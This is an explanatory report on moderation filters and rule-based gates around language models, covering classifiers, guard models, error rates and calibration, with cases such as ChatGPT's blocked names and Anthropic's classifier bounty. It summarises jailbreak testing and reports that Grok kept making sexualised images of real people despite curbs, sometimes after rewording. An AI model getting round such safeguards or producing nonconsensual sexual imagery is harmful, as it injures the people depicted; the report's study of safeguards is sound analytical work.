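# Moderation filters and rule-based gates on AI outputs: whether they can be audited and what they guarantee

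## What an output gate is

An output gate is a check outside an AI model that lets the model's response through, changes it or blocks it. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, place gates between the model and its users to keep out content that a written policy disallows, such as instructions for making weapons. Most of these companies also check what users send in. Gates are also called guardrails, safeguards, content filters or moderation layers. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs and outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce the risk they contain.

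*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) represents an output gate as a function G. A model takes a prompt x and produces a response y, and the user receives y′ = G(y). In the simplest design, the gate computes a risk score S(y) and compares it with a fixed threshold τ. The user gets y if S(y) ≤ τ and nothing if S(y) > τ. The formula doesn't specify where S comes from or who picks τ, so an auditor has to ask about both.

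### One exchange, from prompt to action

An exchange here means one message from a user and the response to it. An input check examines the message first. If it flags the message, the model may never run, and the user or the application's developer receives a refusal or an error code. Otherwise the model generates a response, and an output check scores it.

Operators differ on when the output check runs. OpenAI's guide for developers describes scores that arrive only after the whole response exists. The model generates as usual, so the developer has to hold the text back until the scores arrive. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also runs classifiers during generation. *Handle streaming refusals*, from Anthropic, explains that these can cut a response off while the user is receiving it, so this kind of gate may catch a violation after the user has received part of it. Anthropic's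 *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial text.

Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for its cloud customers, includes a sample record of a blocked response. The filter scored the probability and severity of harm in each of four categories. For "dangerous content", the probability score was 0.95, which Google rates "high", and the severity score was 0.43, or "medium". The probability scores in the other three categories were between 0.11 and 0.23, all "negligible". Google's most lenient blocking threshold stops a response when either score is high, so any of the thresholds would have stopped this one. The system then deleted the text, returned the code "SAFETY" and gave the model no feedback.

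Large operators often chain several checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage gate at Anthropic in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one that uses more. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The first classifier can raise many false alarms, because a flag only triggers a closer look, but it must have few misses. The second classifier never receives what the first one passed, so the miss rate of the whole chain is at least that of its first stage.

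Gates respond in different ways when a score exceeds the threshold. Some block the output, while others have the model rewrite it. Dong and colleagues describe Guardrails AI, a toolkit that responds to a failed check by prompting the model for a corrected answer, which it then checks again. Anthropic's Fable models can hand a flagged request to a less capable Claude model if the developer has enabled this. Later requests in the same conversation then go straight to the substitute for about an hour, so one flag can affect many exchanges. The trade-press article *AI safety controls become transparent* reports that Anthropic at first made some of these downgrades without disclosing them, and began to disclose them after a backlash.

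Other actions apply to the person or the account. OpenAI suggests that developers send flagged content to human reviewers or intervene with accounts that keep submitting it. Anthropic warns users whose prompts seem to break its usage policy, bases warnings to business customers on account-wide thresholds, and closes accounts after repeated violations. It reported 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025. Some of those bans were for other reasons, such as sign-ups from unsupported countries, so the total is not a count of gate decisions.

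### Gates and trained refusals

Developers also train models to decline requests, and the resulting refusal is part of the text the model generates. A gate, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged. Google describes its filters as a barrier that doesn't directly influence the model's behaviour, and Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, distinguish "classifier blocks" from "model refusals". For example, Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with the same specifications and at the same price, but only Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline a request.

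The two kinds of refusal are easy to confuse from outside. Anthropic's developer interface returns the same status, "refusal", for both. A separate field names the classifier that fired, if one did, but it can also be empty when a refusal fits no named category.

The distinction between a gate and a trained model matters for measurement because both can keep an output from reaching the user. In 2025, Anthropic tested an early version of its classifiers with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards. The model alone refused 14% of them. With the gate in place, 4.4% succeeded, so the gate stopped about 95% of the 86% that would have got past the model. An outsider who knew only that 95.6% of the attempts failed could not work out how many the gate had stopped. These figures also come from attacks chosen for a test, which may have little in common with normal traffic.

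### Rules, classifiers and judgment

People in the field often call gates "rule-based" or "heuristic", but the words mean different things. A fixed rule is a condition that a person writes and a program matches exactly, such as a list of banned words. A trained classifier gets its behaviour from labelled examples, so it is not a fixed rule, because nobody wrote down the condition that triggers it. A procedure is heuristic if its makers chose it because it seems to work, without a derivation that bounds its error. A classifier can be heuristic, and most gates are, because people usually choose both the policy text and the threshold by judgment.

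Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised the policy text behind its biology gate. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many of them were harmless. Over the following weeks, its staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rewritten rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related hand-overs by about 85%. The gate still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic set the width of that margin by judgement rather than calculation, weighing inconvenience against risk, and its choice may well be sensible.

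Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifier thresholds to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. This target specifies how often the gate flags conversations, but doesn't limit how many violations it misses. For the low-compute first stage, they chose a threshold that flagged "the vast majority" of the attack examples their own testers had collected.

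Smaller developers have less guidance on where to set a cut-off. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a page on combining OpenAI's classifier with Nvidia's own toolkit, gives a sample script that first blocks whatever OpenAI flags and then applies an extra rule when the score for violence exceeds 0.5. The script thus adds a fixed rule to a trained classifier, and 0.5 is only an example value. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one developer asked how to choose such a number for sexual content in images. A reply noted that OpenAI doesn't return the cut-off behind its own flags, so developers have to guess. OpenAI also warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model.

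### Gates in use in 2026

All the large model providers offer or use gates, though they differ a good deal in what they switch on by default.

OpenAI offers its moderation model for free. The model covers 13 categories, from harassment to graphic violence, and returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. The moderation step can also return an error instead of a score, and the developer's code then determines whether the unchecked response goes out.

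Anthropic builds output gates into six current Claude models, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.1. These gates are safety classifiers with named categories for cyber harm, biological harm, help in developing competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, plus one for other harms. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests that the classifiers block before any output if they fall in categories where it measures few false positives. Anthropic's page describing this policy does not give the false-positive rates.

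Google takes nearly the opposite approach. According to its *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters on Gemini models have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 because Google considers the models safe enough for most uses without them. Protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, stay on and can't be adjusted. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, among those the settings apply to. The Gemini interface for developers blocks on the probability of harm alone, whereas the default method on Google's cloud platform also uses severity. A response with a low probability score and a high severity score could therefore pass on the developer interface but be blocked on the cloud platform at the same setting.

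Microsoft applies default filtering policies to all the OpenAI models it hosts except Whisper, which transcribes speech. These policies combine blocklists with neural classifiers that grade hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity. For models that customers run through its serverless service, Microsoft filters text of medium severity or higher and images of low severity or higher. Customers can define their own controls and choose whether the filters block flagged content or only annotate it.

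Amazon sells Bedrock Guardrails, which Kuamr and colleagues count among the common commercial gates, alongside those of OpenAI and Microsoft. Some gates come with the model, even when another company rents it out. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents how a block by Fable 5's classifiers appears to customers who rent that model through Amazon. Meta and Nvidia supply parts for developers who want to build their own gates. Meta's Llama Guard is a guard model, a language model trained to label prompts and responses as allowed or disallowed, and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails steers conversations along scripted paths. Dong and colleagues write that Llama Guard "lacks guaranteed reliability", since its labels depend on how well the underlying model handles the categories a developer gives it. They were writing in 2024 about the first version, but their criticism isn't specific to Meta.

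### Why operators rely on gates

Retraining a large model is slow and can change its behaviour in unintended ways. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski write in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that a gate appeals to engineers under time pressure because the model needs no retraining, the team can update the filter on its own schedule, and one set of filters serves many applications. In the biology update to Fable 5, for example, Anthropic changed what users could ask by retraining a small classifier. It says that waiting for better safeguards before the launch would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

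Gates now also add little computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers added 23.7% to the computation required, while their successors add about 1%. Most of the reduction comes from the two-stage design and from a first stage that reuses computations the model has already made. Kuamr and colleagues report that judge models, which are general language models prompted to decide whether a text breaks a policy, typically run five to ten times slower than trained classifiers.

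Burt and colleagues, who work for a vendor of AI governance tools, think organisations rely too heavily on gates. Misleading medical advice, for example, may contain no banned word and resemble no category that a filter covers, yet it can do harm and create legal liability. Their commercial interest doesn't undermine this point, because a gate can only apply the policy that somebody wrote for it.

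Much of this technology comes from social media, where platforms had to sort more posts than people could read. Burt and colleagues call guardrails the AI equivalent of content moderation, and OpenAI's evaluation of its moderation model reflects this history. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) compares the model with Perspective API, a service for scoring online comments. The outside datasets for the comparison consist of tweets, posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, Reddit comments and the Jigsaw collection of toxic comments. People wrote all of these to or about other people. A chatbot's answer to a private question is a different kind of text, so good results on these datasets may not carry over to it.

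### Error rates and the base rate

A gate can make two kinds of error. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of true violations it lets through. The over-blocking rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable content it stops. The two rates have different denominators, and most misreadings of them come from overlooking this.

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and 1 in 10,000 of them violates its policy. That share, 0.01%, is the base rate. Suppose also that the gate catches 90% of violations and blocks 0.05% of acceptable exchanges. These figures are illustrative and describe no real product, although the last is close to what Anthropic reports for its newer classifiers. One day then looks like this:

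| | Gate blocks | Gate lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating exchanges | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable exchanges | about 5,000 | about 9,994,000 | 9,999,000 |
| All exchanges | about 5,900 | about 9,994,100 | 10,000,000 |

The miss rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Precision, the share of blocked exchanges that really were violations, is 900 out of about 5,900, or roughly 15%. More than five in six blocks hit somebody who had done nothing wrong, even though the gate leaves 99.95% of acceptable exchanges alone. With b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the over-blocking rate,

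precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f].

When violations are rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. If the base rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the same gate would have a precision of about 64%. At 1 in 100,000, its precision would be below 2%. Because precision changes with the base rate even when the gate stays the same, you can't infer much about precision on one service from a figure measured on another.

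Overall accuracy is misleading here because a gate that blocked nothing would score higher than the gate in the example. It would make 1,000 mistakes a day, for an accuracy of 99.99%, while the example gate makes about 5,100.

Lowering a gate's threshold catches more violations but also blocks more acceptable exchanges. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells one of the gates they compare, hypothesize that any reduction in missed harm must reduce usefulness or convenience. This is close to a truism for a single classifier with a movable threshold, but it looks too strong when comparing different gates. Anthropic's first classifiers had an over-blocking rate of 0.38%, which would block about 38,000 acceptable exchanges a day in the example. Its later system lowered the rate to 0.05%, and the company's testers found fewer ways through it.

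Cunningham and colleagues obtained the 0.05% by running the gate on real traffic and counting how often it fired. This block rate is easy to measure and, because violations are rare, close to the over-blocking rate (0.059% against 0.05% in the example). An operator can learn almost nothing about misses from it. If the example day had contained 2,000 violations instead of 1,000 and the gate had still caught 900, the operator would have recorded the same 5,900 or so blocks and the same precision, but the miss rate would have been 55%.

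## Gates built from fixed rules

A gate made of fixed rules is the easiest kind to inspect, because anyone who has the rules can work out in advance which texts it will stop, without access to the operator's computers or data. Operators use such rules mainly for things they can list, such as banned words, account numbers, the layout of a reply or the topics a customer-service bot may discuss. A Chinese standard requires chatbot providers to keep a library of banned keywords.

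### From text to decision

A rule gate usually starts by normalising the text. To a computer, "Kill" and "kill" are different strings, so the program converts everything to lower case, removes extra spaces and replaces look-alike characters with a standard form. These choices affect what the rules will match. For example, a program that strips accents turns the Spanish word *año* ("year") into *ano* ("anus").

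The program then compares the normalised text with a list of words or with patterns. A pattern, such as "16 digits, with or without spaces between them", can match many different strings. The developer must also decide whether to count matches inside longer words. Counting them means that a ban on "kill" also stops "skill" and "painkiller", but ignoring them lets "killing" through.

Some gates also check the form of a response. With Guardrails AI, as Dong and colleagues describe it, the developer specifies the structure and data types a response must have, and the program checks each response against that specification. Guidance, another toolkit, applies the rule during generation by restricting the model to text that fits a pattern. A response in the right format can still contain false or harmful statements.

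Rules can also contain bugs. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) prints the code for a check that asks a language model to answer yes or no to whether a response is legal, ethical and harmless. The code converts the answer to lower case and treats the response as disallowed if the letters "no" occur anywhere in it, so "Yes, nothing here is harmful" would count as a no. This may seldom happen, since the prompt requests only a yes or no. A reader can find the flaw in a minute by reading the code, but can't inspect a trained classifier the same way.

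### A scripted path in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's open-source toolkit, sits between the user and the model. Developers write "flows" for it in Colang, a language that mixes English with Python. A rule against political talk takes three lines: `define flow politics`, `user ask about politics`, and `bot inform cannot answer`. The second line is the condition and the third is the action. The developer supplies a few sample messages that count as asking about politics. In their tests, Rebedea and colleagues needed at least three samples per category for good performance.

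In the 2023 version, a message goes through three stages:

1. The program gives the message a short label, such as "ask about politics". To do this, it converts the message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the developer's samples with the most similar vectors. A language model receives these samples in a prompt and writes the label.
2. If the label matches a flow, the program takes the next step from that flow. If no flow matches, the language model decides what to do next.
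3. The language model writes a reply that carries out the step.

Only the second stage applies a fixed rule, and only when a flow matches. Suppose a user asks which party has the better tax plan. The bot declines if the model labels this "ask about politics", but if the model labels it "ask about taxes", the politics flow never runs. Rebedea and colleagues had a version of this problem with gpt-3.5-turbo, which produced a wider variety of labels than their other models. They suggest matching labels by similarity in such cases, which should recover some of the lost matches but makes the rule less predictable because it no longer requires an exact match.

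Reading the Colang script therefore shows what the bot should do when a label is right, but not how often labels are right. One of the paper's tests used 231 banking queries across 77 categories. Three queries per category are too few to give a useful error rate for any one of them.

The design is also expensive for a rule-based system because its three stages each need a call to a language model, one after another. Rebedea and colleagues estimate that a reply costs about three times as much and takes about three times as long as an ordinary one. They advise against using the toolkit as the only protection, especially for safety.

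### One word, four texts

Suppose a policy bans threats of violence, and a gate enforces it by blocking any message or response that contains the whole word "kill".

| Text | Breaks the policy? | Contains "kill"? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question: "Will this antibiotic kill the bacteria in my throat?" | No | Yes | Over-blocking |
| News quotation: The court heard that he had written "I will kill you" to a neighbour. | No | Yes | Over-blocking |
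| Paraphrase: "You won't live to see Friday." | Yes | No | Miss |
| German translation of "I will kill you": "Ich bringe dich um." | Yes | No | Miss |

The developer can try to fix each case. An exception for "kill" near "bacteria" allows the medical question, but also "I'll kill you like the bacteria you are". An exception for text in quotation marks allows the court report, but also a threatening letter if the chatbot puts quotation marks around it. Adding "won't live to see" to the list blocks the paraphrase, but it also blocks "My grandmother won't live to see the wedding".

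The German case is worse because the sentence in the table splits the verb *umbringen* in two, so a ban on the dictionary form misses it. A pattern that allows other words between *bringe* and *um* catches the threat, but it also catches "Ich bringe dich um acht nach Hause" ("I'll take you home at eight").

More patience wouldn't solve this, because the policy depends on what a text means in context, while the rule checks only which characters it contains. "I will kill you" is a threat in a letter and a quotation in a court report. A rule that receives only those four words must treat both alike, so it gets one of them wrong. The developer could let the rule examine the surrounding text, but would then have to write patterns for every context that turns a threat into a report of one. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weakness in early AI systems,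 which relied on hand-written rules and scaled poorly to new or complex settings.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024), it stopped partway through its answer, deleted the text and displayed an error message. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. The error appeared whenever either name was anywhere in a prompt, and it ended the chat. Users also found blocks on the Australian mayor Brian Hood, the television anchor David Faber and the Italian lawyer Guido Scorza.

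The evidence suggests that the block was a text match outside the model. The Express Tribune's *Bizarre ChatGPT bug prevents its from mentioning the word ‘David Mayer’* reports that one user got the name "David Mayer" through OpenAI's developer interface, so the model itself could produce it. ChatGPT also answered questions about "David de Rothschild", although his full name is David Mayer de Rothschild. The Wall Street Journal likened the behaviour to a blunt if-then rule. OpenAI didn't confirm this. It first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, and later that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". It then unblocked David Mayer, but the other names still caused errors when The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* appeared that December.

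Past events may explain why several of these names were blocked. ChatGPT had falsely named Hood among those found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers say he had reported the bribes, according to Fortune (2023). Turley had written that ChatGPT invented a sexual-harassment allegation against him, and he told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza had explained publicly how to get OpenAI to delete personal data, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that the company handled his own request by blocking his name. Other blocks have no obvious explanation. Zittrain, for example, said he had not asked for one.

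If the rule was meant to prevent false claims about a few people, it was a poor fit, because it also stopped true statements and affected everyone who shared a listed name. One David Mayer was a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used his name as an alias, and the professor's family told The New York Times that this had disrupted his travel, bank transfers and letters. It's unclear whether the ChatGPT block had anything to do with him, but in both cases an exact match on his name caused problems. A block on "Brian Hood" would also miss a false accusation that identified him only by his office.

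### The restrictions on Grok's image editing

xAI's chatbot Grok can edit photographs, and by January 2026 many users were having it undress or sexualise pictures of real people, including some children. The company's first response was to limit image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the separate Grok app stayed open to everyone. On 14 January, X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, as reported in Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). It also added further restrictions in places where such images are illegal.

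Software can check almost exactly whether an account pays and which country a request comes from, but neither condition depends on what an image shows. The restriction on revealing clothing does depend on the image, but X did not explain how its system recognises a real person or revealing clothing, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses fixed rules, a classifier or both.

Nine reporters tested Grok's new curbs for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They submitted photographs of themselves and one another, all clothed, and told Grok that the people in them had not consented. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. The samples are small enough that chance could explain the drop, and the company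 did not answer when asked whether it had changed anything between the tests. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests every time.

The restrictions failed to block many of the reporters' requests, but the reporters chose the prompts, so these percentages are not a miss rate for ordinary traffic. The reporters found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced as many of these images, while the chatbot still made them on request. Quartz also found that rewording a request sometimes got it through.

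The reporters could learn little about the gate even from the failed requests. Of the 24 prompts that did not yield a sexualised image, Grok answered only seven with a message that the request was inappropriate. In other cases it gave no response, displayed a generic error or produced pictures of somebody else.

The European Commission announced an investigation into X on 26 January, and Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, was also investigating. Neither had published findings when the Reuters test appeared on 3 February.

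In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) argues that xAI could have blocked these requests easily because they follow distinctive patterns. He built a filter for them in about an hour. He says it handles coded language, hypothetical questions and several languages, but he had not tried it on a second set of examples, and his company sells this kind of tool. The filter uses a language model that reads a written policy, so his result does not support using word lists, even if he is right.

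### Where fixed rules work well

Fixed rules do much better when the disallowed items form a closed set with an exact definition. Payment card numbers, for example, end in a check digit. To test a number, a program doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, which developers use for testing, the total is 30.

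Suppose a gate removes spaces and hyphens and then blocks every 16-digit string that passes this test. It will catch every valid 16-digit card number written in digits. It will also block about one in ten random 16-digit strings, such as order numbers, because the first 15 digits leave only one correct choice for the last. The developer can derive both figures without collecting any data, so this rule isn't heuristic. A card number spelled out in words would still get through.

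A format check can be just as exact. A program can verify with certainty that a response is valid JSON (a common data format) or that a refund field contains a number no higher than 100. Rules about where data may flow can even make it possible to prove a property of a whole system.

Rules have practical advantages too. A word list runs in a tiny fraction of a second on ordinary hardware, although this matters less now that some classifiers also need little compute. Anyone who runs the same list on the same text will always get the same result. An operator can also correct a mistake by deleting a line, whereas a classifier may need new training data. If ChatGPT's block on "David Mayer" was a list entry, that would explain how OpenAI could lift it within days.

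### What the rules leave out

An auditor who has the complete rules can determine whether any given text will match. The miss rate also depends on which texts people and models actually produce:

miss rate = 1 − P(match | violation).

The last term is the probability that a text matches a rule, given that it violates the policy. Suppose 1,000 threats pass through an English-language service and 600 of them contain the word "kill". The one-word gate then has a miss rate of 40%. On a service with users in many languages, perhaps only 250 of 1,000 threats contain the word, and the miss rate is 75%. The rule is easy to read but identical on both services, so an auditor who wants to measure their miss rates needs a sample of the violations on each, including those that matched no rule.

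## Gates built from classifiers and language models

A classifier trained on many labelled threats can catch "You won't live to see Friday" even though nobody has put the phrase on a list, because it can generalise to new wordings. But people can't work out which texts the classifier will stop just by reading it, so they have to run it on examples and count its errors.

### How a guard model is made

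OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to build a safety classifier, which the company used for its own moderation model. Developers collect thousands of examples, label them safe or unsafe under a policy, and train the classifier to match the labels as closely as possible. The policy text is not an input, so where the examples are inconsistent or sparse, the classifier can unintentionally depart from the policy. Changing the policy requires new labels and retraining.

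OpenAI's researchers published a paper on this approach in 2022, and the labelled texts they released with it are still used as a test set. For Llama Guard, released in 2023, Meta trained a language model to follow an instruction to classify a conversation under a list of risk categories. The model generates "safe" or "unsafe", and names a category for unsafe conversations. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a newer guard model, describes this design as one of the most widely used among open guard models, which anyone can download. Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are later guard models, and Qwen3Guard has a version that checks text as it is generated.

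The score comes from the step at which the model produces that one word. For every word it could generate next, a language model computes a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the word more likely. As Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, explain, a program can take the logits of the two labels and rescale them so that the results add up to 1:

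P(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / [e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe)].

If the logits are 4 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the softmax score for "unsafe" is about 0.95. Softmax turns any two numbers into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so having that form doesn't make the score a meaningful probability.

Developers can also have a language model write synthetic conversations for training, as Anthropic does from its classifiers' constitutions. They then don't have to wait for real violations, which are rare. But the synthetic conversations may differ from what users write, and Cunningham and colleagues say data closer to real traffic is one of the things that could improve their classifiers.

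### When the policy is a prompt

A judge model needs no training for the task because the developer writes the policy into its prompt. To change the policy, the developer edits the prompt.

General models can work well as gates. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tests gates on text, images and other media, and two of its top three are general models not trained as guards. The best general model, MiMo-V2.5, scores 91.9 for safety, usefulness and reliability combined, compared with 86.0 for the best specialised guard. *BELLS-O* (2026) tests general models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI alongside Llama Guard 4 and the commercial moderation services, since a developer can choose any of them for the same job.

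A judge model's error rates can depend on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with the policy. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave general models about 1,400 texts from seven public test sets and asked them to answer (A) to flag a text or (B) to leave it alone. Hu then swapped the two letters for four of the models on three of the test sets. In four of the 12 combinations, the model switched from mainly over-blocking to mainly missing violations, or the reverse. On a set of moral judgments, the over-blocking rate of Google's Gemma-2-9B fell from 26% to 4%, while its miss rate rose from 6% to 46%.

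Rewording the instruction had a milder effect. It reversed the main type of error in only one of the 12 combinations, although it cut the over-blocking rate of Llama-3.1-8B on one test set from 97% to 49%. These are small, older models, and larger ones may be steadier. Even so, an operator who edits the prompt shouldn't assume the old error rates still apply.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that trained guards give different scores to paraphrases of the same response, and that the scores vary more for smaller guards than for larger ones.

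### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, combines features of guards and judges. Anyone can download it, in versions with about 120 billion or 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The developer supplies a policy and the content to classify. The model then generates a chain of thought, which is written reasoning about how the policy applies, and gives a conclusion. OpenAI trained both versions to apply whatever policy they receive, so a developer can change the rules without retraining.

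The approach comes from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained it on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded it for matching human experts' judgments. OpenAI often launches a new product with a strict policy and loosens the policy as it learns more about the risks.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a "multi-policy accuracy" of 46.3% for the larger model, 43.6% for the smaller one and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a much more powerful general model. Safety Reasoner reached 52.2%. The measure is unusually strict because each test gives the model several policies at once, and an answer counts as correct only if the labels for all of them match the reference labels. A score below 50% therefore does not by itself show that a model is useless as a gate.

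OpenAI doesn't state how many policies each test included. If each test had five policies and errors were independent across them, a model that applied each policy correctly 86% of the time would get all five right about 46% of the time. With ten policies, it would need to be right about 93% of the time on each to get the same result. OpenAI's figure also combines misses with over-blocking, so readers can't work out either rate from it.

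OpenAI also reports F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of violations that a gate catches) and precision into one number. On the test set from 2022, both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9% and Safety Reasoner scored 82.8%, a difference that is not statistically significant. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, Safety Reasoner and gpt-5-thinking scored slightly higher than gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's multilingual test used general-knowledge questions, so it didn't measure how well the models classify content in other languages.

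OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. The models are also slow and take a lot of computation to run on everything, so for biology and self-harm, the company first runs small classifiers to pick out relevant content and uses Safety Reasoner only on that. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computation, far more than Anthropic reports for its classifiers.

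Developers can read the model's chain of thought to see why it flagged a text, which they can't do with an ordinary classifier. But OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented material, including wording that doesn't reflect the policy. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model applied the policy as written.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers++ to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, this gate uses data from inside the model it protects. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations at each step. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results together and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

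p = σ(w · a + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Here *a* stands for the activations, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *c*. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

Each label used to train the probe applies to a whole exchange, but the gate has to act during the response. A harmful answer may open with an innocent sentence. Weighting every token equally in training would raise that sentence's score, even though such sentences also open harmless answers. The team therefore gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. They also averaged the logits over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word couldn't trigger the gate.

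In operation, the probe scores every exchange as the model generates its response. If the score stays below a threshold, nothing else happens. Otherwise, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic made from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and this classifier scores the response together with the conversation that led to it. About 5.5% of traffic gets this far. The gate then combines the two logits:

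z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

Suppose the probe's logit is 1, a score of 0.73, and the classifier's is −2, a score of 0.12. The combined logit is −0.35, a score of 0.41, so a low classifier score can outweigh a moderately high probe score. On human testers' attempts to break the gate, the probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, which may be why combining them helps. In the experiments behind this design, the team chose the weights that gave the best result on the test data. This somewhat inflates the result, though equal weights did almost as well.

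The gate's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a "shadow deployment" in December 2025, in which it scored live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on it. The new design doesn't account for all of the fall from 0.38%, because the team's own version of the older system refused only 0.073%. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. These measurements also came from different periods.

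Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were refused and doesn't report how many of the refused queries were harmful. Under either definition, the figure doesn't measure the share of harmful queries that get through.

To learn what the gate missed, the team offered testers rewards of up to $35,000 for defeating it. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one "high-risk vulnerability", which the team defines as a method that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found a method that got this much detail on all eight.

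One finding in 198,000 attempts is too few to rank the gate reliably against its predecessors. Testers had found five in 569,000 attempts on the previous two-stage version. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 findings on average, and one or none about half the time. Experts outside the reward programme, using substantial effort and automated tools, also defeated the previous version on all eight questions, which the paid testers had not done.

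The optional hand-overs in Anthropic's later Fable models make a false alarm less disruptive to the user. An operator can then use a lower threshold, but a hand-over still counts as over-blocking if the request was acceptable.

### What a score of 0.9 means

If a gate gives a message a score of 0.9, it is tempting to conclude that the message has a 90% chance of breaking the policy. This is true only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the messages with that score really are violations. To check calibration, a tester groups labelled items by score and compares the average score in each group with the share of violations. The numbers in this reliability table are invented:

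| Score | Items | Average score | Violations | Share of violations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 400 | 0.05 | 60 | 15% | 10 points |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 50 | 0.30 | 18 | 36% | 6 points |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 24 | 48% | 2 points |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 55 | 55% | 15 points |
| 0.8 to 1 | 400 | 0.95 | 300 | 75% | 20 points |

This gate is overconfident at both ends. The highest-scoring group of items has an average score of 0.95, but one in four of those items is acceptable. In the lowest-scoring group, where the scores imply almost no violations, 15% of the items are violations.

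The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of items in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share_b − score_b|,

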